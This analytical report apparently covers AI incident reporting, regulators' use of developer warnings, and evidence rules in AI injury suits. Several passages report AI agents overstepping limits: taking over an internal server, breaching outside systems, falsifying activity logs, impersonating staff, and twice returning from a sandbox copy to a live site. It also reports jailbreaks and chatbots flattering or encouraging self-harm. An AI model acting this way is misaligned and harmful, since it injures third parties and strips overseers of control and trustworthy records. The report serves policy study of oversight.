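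Official and proposed incident reporting forms differ in the information they collect. Sidhu and colleagues compare a European Commission template, the OECD's framework and a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Under the Commission's template, reporters give a likely cause first and the definite one in the final report, while under the other two they give detailed categories of cause at the outset. CSET's proposal also includes system cards and other technical documents, and the OECD's framework covers how much autonomy the system had and whether several systems interacted. Even a simple field such as an incident's "end date" can be ambiguous, because it could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day people stopped suffering harm.

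Reports should also include how much people were using the system. Abraham and colleagues explain that a count of incidents depends on the risk of each use, the amount of use, and the chance that someone reports a problem. If a developer reports ten incidents in a million agent runs one year and twenty in four million the next, the rate has halved even though the count has doubled.

### Who should receive it?

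The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors". These actors need different information. A victim needs to know which passwords to replace, other developers need to know about a flaw they may share, and a regulator needs enough detail to judge the company's repairs. Sending all of this to everyone would expose weaknesses to attackers. If the company reports to only one office, that office has to work out whom else to warn.

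Arnold and Llerena argue that once a company has written a report, most of the work is done, so officials should pass it to whoever can use it, as long as they can keep it confidential. For national security risks, they think the recipients should usually be federal agencies. The FRONTIER Act would send reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill gives this official no money and doesn't require the official to escalate a report. The new office could easily end up with unread reports, like the invented one.

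CSET prefers an independent outside body, such as a government agency or a professional association. Companies might be more candid with an independent body, but one without the power to order repairs would have to rely on someone else to do so. California has settled who receives reports, but not how the recipient should sort them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

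### GovAI's seven recommendations

The most complete set of proposals from the months after the Hugging Face breach comes from GovAI, whose September brief by Zaheed Kara recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of the more serious incidents and near misses
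4. make it easier to identify who is responsible for an agent
5. specify which data developers must keep
6. try out safe harbours, which reduce or remove penalties for those who report under set conditions, to encourage early and candid reports
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

#### Near misses and internal testing

The events of 2026 strongly support the first two recommendations, because a rule that covered only harm or only released models would not have applied to the takeover of OpenAI's internal server.

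Report overload is a serious objection to mandatory near-miss reporting, though the short notices in the invented example would reduce the load. Enforcement may be a harder problem. When an accident injures someone, the victim can reveal that the company failed to report it, but often only the company knows about a near miss. Unless officials can inspect logs, a mandatory rule will therefore mostly bind honest companies. Near-miss reports are also sensitive because they may describe weaknesses the company hasn't fixed yet.

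Developers run many tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, and reporting every time one succeeds would be pointless. A sensible rule would exempt behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, unless it extended beyond the test.

#### Independent investigation

A company's own report can leave out its mistakes, and the voluntary investigation of the Hugging Face breach did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. A legal mandate would let investigators choose their own questions. Investigators could see trade secrets and unrepaired flaws, so they would need strict confidentiality rules. Investigations would also be expensive, which is a good reason to follow GovAI and limit them to sufficiently serious events.

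The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 on the model of the NTSB, shows that this approach is promising but fragile. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the board's 2024 report on a breach of Microsoft's email service identified root causes and led to changes. But the board had no power to demand documents and was not established by statute. In January 2025 the administration dissolved it while it was investigating Chinese hacking of telephone companies. The FRONTIER Act would repeat part of this weakness, because it gives the office that receives reports no power to investigate.

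Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the way developers train some models gives the models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that science has no reliable method for minimising this problem. Crash investigators don't face the same difficulty. People investigating an AI incident can ask the model why it did something, but they should check its answer against records it could not alter.

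#### Agent attribution

If Hugging Face had been able to trace the agents to OpenAI, it could have asked the company to stop them and look for other victims.

Developers could attach a signed identifier to their agents' internet traffic so that a website can tell who is responsible. This would work well for an agent that reaches a real visa form by mistake, but less well for one that has escaped its restrictions, because it might use stolen accounts or route its traffic through somebody else's server. Developers would also need records of their agents' outgoing connections and a contact who could match them to a victim's logs. Universal identifiers could make it easier to track ordinary people who use agents, and criminals would leave them off.

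#### Data preservation

Data preservation is probably the easiest of GovAI's recommendations to justify, because most of the others depend on it. OpenAI was able to find the Medicare breach almost two months later only because it still had records of the agent's run. However, full transcripts are costly to store and may contain customers' private information. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names.

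A law could limit the cost by requiring basic logs for every run and much fuller records once someone suspects an incident. These would have to include the model's version, instructions and tools, and the decisions staff made about it. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their activity records, so the main copy should be kept where agents cannot change it. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs.

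#### Correction

Reports improve safety only if someone acts on them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) cites evidence that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standardised corrective actions. It also cites research that attributes sharp falls in deaths to transport safety boards, but only in high-income countries, which suggests that a board needs capable institutions around it.

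NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) tells developers to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after taking down the server its agents had seized, and the Hugging Face breach followed. A binding rule could require a developer to show an outside expert that its repair works before restarting. The requirement would delay legitimate research, so it makes the most sense where an agent has already defeated a serious safeguard.

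### Open models and agents that run elsewhere

GovAI's recommendations, like the state laws, focus on frontier developers, but other organisations sometimes run the agents. In October an evaluation firm, Trajectory Labs, gave frontier agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. They tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory sent them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one.

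Nobody was harmed and no rule required either organisation to report the incident, but both published accounts. Trajectory admitted a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, and Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before testing, monitor the tests and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks that knowing the other side would publish did more to encourage candour than any law. That pressure exists only when the victim notices the agents and can identify who sent them.

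With open models, there may be no company that can see what happened, because the developer receives no logs from copies that other people run. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They add that half of the agents people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed to run in unconstrained environments.

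Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on training computation cannot account for agents. A small model with a bank password and permission to act alone may be more dangerous than a much larger one that only answers questions. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting in which it works. They would also spread reporting across the supply chain, from the developer to the businesses that adapt, host and use the model.

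The drawback is that the number of organisations with a duty to report could rise from a handful to many thousands, including small firms with no safety staff. Matias and Zhang suggest shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper. It would also help to require small businesses to report only when their agents hurt someone or get into another organisation's systems, while frontier developers would also report near misses and alarming test results. Governments would still have to decide who reports when several companies each see part of an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as work still to be done.

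When a criminal is running an AI agent, the first reports will have to come from victims, who may not know that AI was involved. Forms for reporting ordinary cyberattacks could include a question about signs that the intruder was an agent, such as changing tactics faster than a person could, and a request to keep any prompts or code it left behind. Investigators could then look for the same pattern across victims, even if they never found out who started the agent.

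## How do regulators use a developer's own warnings?

A developer can't control how officials use a warning it publishes. In 2026, officials held developers to their promises, restricted models that developers had warned about, compared developers' warnings with their advertising, and cited disclosures as a reason for new laws.

### Holding a company to its own promises

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. For models in that category, the framework requires safeguards to prevent the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research and hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI had violated SB 53's requirement to follow its own framework.

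OpenAI denied this. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

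OpenAI first gave its interpretation of the rule when it applied it, in the system card for the model it was releasing. It could have changed the framework beforehand, as SB 53 allows. The timing made it hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI was clarifying the rule or making an excuse.

SB 53 bans developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Suppose the maker of the invented hospital agent were a large developer and said it had run every test in its framework when it had skipped one. That statement could break the law even if the agent never hurt anyone.

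The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public, because OpenAI published its interpretation. But the exception covers only statements, so it would not be a defence if a court found that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework.

California's attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law sets a low standard because a company can adopt any plan it likes and need only follow it and be honest about it. A developer that had never promised these safeguards would not have faced the allegation.

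Officials can also enforce a promise without an AI law. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. After several young people who had used ChatGPT died, the attorneys general told OpenAI's board that the company's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that requirement, as MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) reported.

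### Restricting a model: Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. In tests, the model had found hidden software flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human effort. Anthropic gave access to a small group of vetted organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the heads of five major banks about the model, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell has no doubt that the meeting reflected Anthropic's talks with the government about what Mythos could do. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported that the Fed had no access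 to the model for at least three months. Powell was therefore probably relying on what Anthropic or other agencies had said.

The government later gathered its own evidence. At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. An unnamed official then confirmed that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

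#### The export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of the model with safeguards against hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5 without a licence. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

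Reuters and Bloomberg both saw Lutnick's letter but gave different accounts of its reasons for the restrictions. Reuters reported that it cited an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia obtaining the models (iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Bloomberg's story, carried by NewsTimes (2026), said that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts could be accurate if the letter named a legal ground without giving evidence for it.

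An administration official told Axios that the trigger was another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos (*Scoop*, 2026). That company was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. A source quoted in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

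#### Which of Anthropic's statements did officials use?

None of these accounts of the letter mentions a warning from Anthropic. Officials later used the company's words to defend the decision in public. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and argued that a way around a cyberweapon's safeguards must be serious (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)). In the same post, Sacks wrote that Anthropic had always said safety must be the top priority, but had now put its consumer product first.

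Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that another official said Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had disclosed at launch that probably no developer could prevent every jailbreak, and that someone would probably find one that unlocked a wide range of the model's abilities. Anthropic meant this as an honest account of a limit that all developers face, but the official treated that knowledge as evidence of recklessness.

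Anthropic said that the jailbreak it had seen was narrow and exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order. Four members of Congress asked in a letter of 18 June whether the Commerce Department had judged all models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

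The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic's April warning made officials pay attention to the model, but on the available evidence, the order followed from Amazon's report and Anthropic's response to it.

### Comparing advertising with what a company knew

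*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 1 June, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The case relies partly on the state's consumer protection law, which prohibits statements likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company that knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive can owe up to $10,000 per violation. Evidence of what OpenAI knew could therefore greatly increase the penalty.

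The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurances that safety is "core to our mission" and that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It contrasts these with other statements by the company and Altman, some of which are much better evidence than others.

| Statement | How Florida uses it | How useful it is as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4: the model may give "advice on committing crimes" | OpenAI knew that ChatGPT could help users plan dangerous acts | Strong evidence of knowledge, because it is specific and concerns the product itself |
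| OpenAI's April 2025 post on GPT-4o: its answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" | OpenAI released a model that flattered vulnerable users | Good evidence of the flaw, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew before the release |
| Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world | Altman knew the dangers and ignored them | Weak, because it came years before ChatGPT and was about AI in general |

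OpenAI could also cite the GPT-4 report in its defence, as evidence that it disclosed the danger. Florida's best answer is that parents see advertisements, not technical reports, and the state says the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The complaint also quotes the report without including a passage in which OpenAI described training meant to improve the model's behaviour. A court would need to read the quotation together with that passage to judge what the company knew and what it had done about it.

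Florida also relies on accounts from insiders. It alleges in its complaint that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of the months needed, and that the company's preparedness team later admitted the process was "squeezed". If Florida can prove this, it will be more damaging than Altman's old predictions, because it bears directly on whether OpenAI's assurances about testing were true.

State attorneys general made similar use of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach. On 3 August, thirteen days after the company announced its role, fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve eleven categories of records, and copied some of the category descriptions from its announcement. OpenAI had written that the test prompted its models to pursue "advanced exploitation using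 complex attack paths". The attorneys general quoted that phrase to define the tests they wanted stopped.

Besides OpenAI, the regulators cited Hugging Face's technical account and Reuters' interviews with people familiar with OpenAI, including reports of earlier warning signs that the company had left out of its announcement.

### Arguing for new laws

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach even though California's law, as the state interprets it, did not require a report. The disclosure exposed a gap in the law. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a legal duty to disclose hacks by AI agents, and on 21 August OpenAI asked California for a stronger law.

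A company that uses its own incident to argue for a law can also propose terms that suit it. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's request might protect its lead by hindering competitors. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier (The Next Web).

The Australian government began planning tougher rules based on its own conclusions about the Medicare breach. OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach probably strengthened the case for the rules.

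### Do candid companies attract more scrutiny?

Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The official reactions of 2026 partly support this.

| Disclosure | Official reaction | What officials criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Mythos' hacking abilities, April | Bank briefing and cooperation on testing | Little at first |
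| Anthropic on the likelihood of jailbreaks, June | Export controls, after Amazon's report | Its alleged refusal to fix a jailbreak |
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, July | Letter from fifteen attorneys general; investigations in California and the EU | Poor containment and missed warnings; in the EU, an inadequate report |
| OpenAI on the Medicare portal, September | Public rebuke and plans for tougher rules | The break-in |
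| Anthropic on the visa applications and police tip, October | White House demand for immediate disclosure; complaint from Philadelphia police | Delay |

Officials did not object to the disclosures themselves, but they might never have learned of some events without them. The State Department said the visa applications had never compromised its systems, so Anthropic might have avoided the White House's attention if it had said nothing. Hoefer adds that a candid report may reveal what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, information a regulator or prosecutor needs to build a case.

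Staying silent is riskier for a developer when someone else can discover the event. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. When outside researchers exposed the RubyGems case, OpenAI had to explain what happened and got no credit for coming forward. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million in legal work and lost business, while being caught hiding it costs $50 million. Silence is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 20%. The chance is probably lower than that for many near misses inside a developer's own systems.

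There is also evidence that regulators treat open developers better. After its April warning, Anthropic worked with the government on a restricted release and on testing, and faced no export controls for two months. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the controls on the company's response to problems with the new release, not on its warnings. When Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, the stated reason was "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). However, that decision rewarded cooperation under pressure, not a voluntary warning.

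OpenAI offers a rough comparison because it was less outspoken about safety than Anthropic but still faced restrictions that month. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. However, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by penalties. The difference may have had little to do with candour. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and EFF, a digital rights group, calls the government's treatment of the company retaliation. Sacks denied any connection.

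Other developers may still conclude that saying less is safer. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models (Fortune, 2026). The administration has reportedly offered lighter treatment to companies that volunteer reports. This might reassure some developers, but the offer would not bind the fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI.

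## Can a developer's own warnings be used against it in court?

Private plaintiffs also use developers' warnings, and no federal offer of leniency binds them. US rules of evidence will usually let them introduce a developer's own statements in court. It is harder to say how much those statements prove, and no court has published a ruling on that question in a case about an AI developer's safety documents or its executives' warnings.

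### How a warning becomes evidence

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that one side offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts normally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made it. But under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a statement is not hearsay when the opposing side offers it against the party that made it. The rule also covers statements by people whom a company authorised to speak on the subject, and statements that employees made, while still employed, about matters within their jobs.

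Suppose the patient who received the overdose in the invented hospital example sues the agent's maker. In federal court, the patient's lawyers could show the jury the system card reporting that the agent used stray passwords, and an engineer's email about the same tests, because both are the company's own statements.

California's state courts, where many of the AI cases are pending, are stricter about employees' statements. The speaker generally must have had authority to speak for the company, and an ordinary engineer may not have had it. A court could still admit the email to show that the company had notice of a problem, since the email can give notice even if the engineer was wrong.

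The date of a statement can matter too. Altman said in mid-2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. OpenAI wasn't founded until that December, so the remark is not the company's statement. It is easier to use against Altman personally, and some plaintiffs have sued both him and OpenAI, as in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

A plaintiff must also prove that the person made the statement. A newspaper's account of a quotation is itself hearsay, so lawyers look for a recording, the original document or a witness.

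Next, the statement must be relevant, meaning that it makes some fact that matters in the case more or less likely. Even then, the judge may exclude it under Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof. Prejudice is unfair here if jurors might punish the company for something other than what it did to this plaintiff. Talk of human extinction in a trial about one overdose could have that effect. Evidence isn't unfair just because it hurts the company. California has similar rules on relevance and prejudice.

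### What a warning can prove

The table shows how the patient might use documents from the agent's maker. All of them are invented.

| What the patient wants to prove | Document | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | System card: the agent used a stray password in 12 of 400 blocked tasks | A reasonable company would have expected this to happen again |
| Knowledge | An email giving the sales director that result before the hospital bought the agent | The people selling the agent knew |
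| A feasible safer design | A test of a version that had to ask permission before using any password, and always did | The company could have prevented the overdose |
| Disregard of danger | A message from the chief executive: "Ship it anyway, hospitals won't notice" | It supports punitive damages |

Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish a defendant. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists product cases in which they have done so, including some where a company knew its product endangered users and did not warn them. In California, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or managing agent was to blame. A message acknowledging a danger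 would therefore matter much more if it came from the chief executive than from a junior engineer.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation". They say the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence of foreseeability, and that those companies' lawyers will press them to say less. This is commentary, not law, and it applies better to some documents than to others. Toning down interviews would remove little useful evidence, because plaintiffs can get internal test results through discovery even if the company never published them. A company could avoid creating such results only by testing less or writing less down.

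### Why a warning of catastrophe may prove little about one injury

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. A family suing over a suicide has to prove that a particular chatbot was defective or that its maker was careless, and that this contributed to the death. Amodei could hold the same view whether or not Anthropic's chatbot ever gave dangerous advice to a suicidal user, so his estimate hardly changes the probability of any fact the family has to prove.

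More specific warnings are more useful as evidence. An injury is often legally foreseeable if the company should have expected that general kind of harm, even if it didn't foresee exactly how the injury would happen. In a 2023 report, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 might give "advice on committing crimes", so the report is relevant to a case in which a user allegedly got such advice.

A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, may test how far a developer's own warnings can be used against it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. The GPT-4 report is fair evidence that OpenAI foresaw that criminals would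 ask its models for help, but it does not show that OpenAI could have recognised this user as a would-be killer or that the chatbot's replies caused the attack.

### When a warning helps the developer

A developer can defeat a failure-to-warn claim by showing that it adequately warned the people who needed a warning. If the hospital's buyers had read about stray passwords in the system card and left a password on the network anyway, the agent's developer would have a good argument. The same card would help much less against a claim by the family of a teenager who used a chatbot on a phone, because few teenagers read system cards. A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" also does little to warn users that it may encourage self-harm.

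Even a clear warning may not excuse a dangerous design if the company could reasonably have made a safer one. The patient could argue that the agent should have asked permission before using a password, regardless of any warning on the card.

A developer can also present its warnings as part of a record of care. VandeHei and Allen expect defence lawyers to argue that the companies often spoke about dangers and took pains to protect users. This argument will work best where a company can show what it did about each danger it described. If a company gave a precise warning and then did nothing, the warning would be strong evidence that it knew about the danger and would do little to show that it took care.

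The hearsay rule makes this defence a little harder. A company can use its system card to show that customers received a warning, but generally not to prove that its tests were thorough. For that, it needs a witness the other side can question. But if the plaintiff quotes only part of a document, Federal Rule 106 lets the company introduce any other part that in fairness the jury should consider at the same time. In federal court, OpenAI could use this rule to show a jury the passage about training that Florida left out when it quoted the GPT-4 report.

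### Rule 407 and repairs made after an injury

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 reduces the risk that a jury will treat a company's repair of a dangerous product as an admission of fault. If a company takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use that measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. For example, if the maker of the hospital agent blocked the use of stray passwords after the overdose, the patient could not offer that change as proof that the original agent was defective.

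The patient could still use the change to show that the company controlled the agent's settings or that such a block was possible, but only if the company disputed that point. The company could therefore often keep the evidence out by conceding. The patient could also use the change to contradict a witness who testified that nobody could have made the agent safer. Judges apply this exception cautiously, because almost any defence witness will say something that a later repair seems to contradict.

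Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit. This limit matters for AI models because developers change them so often. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering and published an explanation. That August, a ChatGPT user named Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. Rule 407 would not keep the withdrawal out of a case about those deaths, because OpenAI made it before they happened.

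Courts also tend not to apply the rule to repairs made by someone other than the defendant. Many do not apply it to repairs a government ordered, reasoning that a company needs no encouragement to make a change when it has no choice.

California's version, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, differs in that it does not apply to strict liability claims, in which a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. The state's supreme court established this limit in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

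| Can the plaintiff use the repair? | Federal court | California state court |
|---|---|---|
| To prove negligence | No | No |
| To prove a defect under strict liability | No | Yes |
| To show that a safer design was feasible, if the company disputes it | Yes | Yes |
| If the repair came before this plaintiff's injury | Yes | Yes |

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco state court, and the company then introduced parental controls that September. If the case goes to trial there, the parents may be able to cite the new controls as proof that the earlier product was defective, but not that OpenAI was negligent. The judge would have to tell jurors to consider the controls for one claim and ignore them for the other, which would be hard to do.

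#### Do investigation reports get the same protection?

After an incident, a company usually investigates before it repairs anything. Most federal courts do not extend Rule 407's protection for repairs to the investigation. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a case about a logging machine that caught fire, a federal appeals court held that the rule did not cover the manufacturer's analysis of the fire, even though such an analysis often leads to a repair. Some courts have been more protective. In *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld the exclusion of a police department's internal investigation and disciplinary proceedings.

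Under the majority approach, if Hugging Face sued, it could probably use the chronology in OpenAI's technical report on the breach, including the staff's advice in June that there was no need to stop the run and the decision to resume testing on 7 July. Rule 407 would probably exclude the changes OpenAI made afterwards, at least as proof of fault. OpenAI did not write the outside investigators' report, so a court might treat it as hearsay unless OpenAI had adopted its findings. An expert witness could still rely on it in forming an opinion.

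A company therefore gets more protection for fixing a flaw than for writing down why it existed. Having lawyers direct the investigation may keep some of the analysis confidential, but it also makes the analysis harder to share. A few industries have statutory privileges for such reports, but AI developers have no comparable protection.

### The chatbot cases

Most of the injury suits against AI developers concern chatbots. More than 20 were pending against OpenAI alone in June 2026, according to Stan, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The lawyers in the Lines case make a typical set of claims:

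- strict liability for a defective design
- strict liability for failure to warn
- negligent design and negligent failure to warn
- violation of California's Unfair Competition Law
- negligent undertaking.

Besides a developer's warnings, plaintiffs can use its promises to support a claim of negligent undertaking. Under this doctrine, someone who takes on the job of protecting others must do it with reasonable care. If a company announces that its chatbot will direct suicidal users to a crisis line, a plaintiff can argue that the company took on that task and did it badly. The plaintiff would generally also have to show that the company's effort increased the danger or that someone relied on that effort.

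The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The developer, Character.AI, argued that strict product liability did not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains.

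Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) reads the order as finding that the app is a product when the alleged defect is in its design, not in the ideas it expresses. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The judge therefore did not find that the app was defective, and the case settled before the plaintiff had to prove that it was.

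The table separates what plaintiffs allege from what courts have decided.

| Case | Allegation | Latest known ruling or stage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | A chatbot's design contributed to a boy's suicide, and its maker did not warn of the danger | Claims could proceed (May 2025) | None, because the parties settled |
| Raine | ChatGPT failed to disengage, and OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety | No decision on duty, defect or causation by January 2026 | None known |
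| Twelve coordinated ChatGPT cases | ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm | A court ordered coordination (February 2026) | None known |
| Lyons | ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's suicide, and OpenAI did not warn of the risks | Judge refused to halt the case (April 2026) | None known |
| Florida State University | ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case | None known |
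| Doe | ChatGPT would help a stalker plan threats and violence | Judge kept the man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over chat logs (April 2026) | None known |

None of these rulings decided whether a jury may hear a developer's safety documents or its executives' warnings, or what those statements prove, but some of the procedural orders will affect how courts reach these questions.

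The cases listed in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) began in Los Angeles and San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the total at twelve. Coordination normally puts the preparation for trial before one judge, so one decision about access to OpenAI's test results could affect all twelve cases. Coordination also spares OpenAI from disputing the same documents in each case.

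Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court over his suicide, while a separate state case concerns the killing of his mother. OpenAI wanted the federal court to defer to the state case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused because there was "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one. Both suits include strict liability claims, so if OpenAI changed ChatGPT after the deaths, a state jury might hear about the change as evidence of a defect while a federal jury did not, even though both deaths happened on the same day and involved the same product.

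The order in the Doe case shows how quickly a court can obtain records in an emergency. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI had only days to give the woman's lawyers her former boyfriend's conversations. Those logs contain only what one user and the chatbot wrote. To show what OpenAI knew about the danger in general, a plaintiff needs the company's tests, emails and complaints from other users.

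### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a court order stopping the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, rather than compensation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

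#### The legal theory

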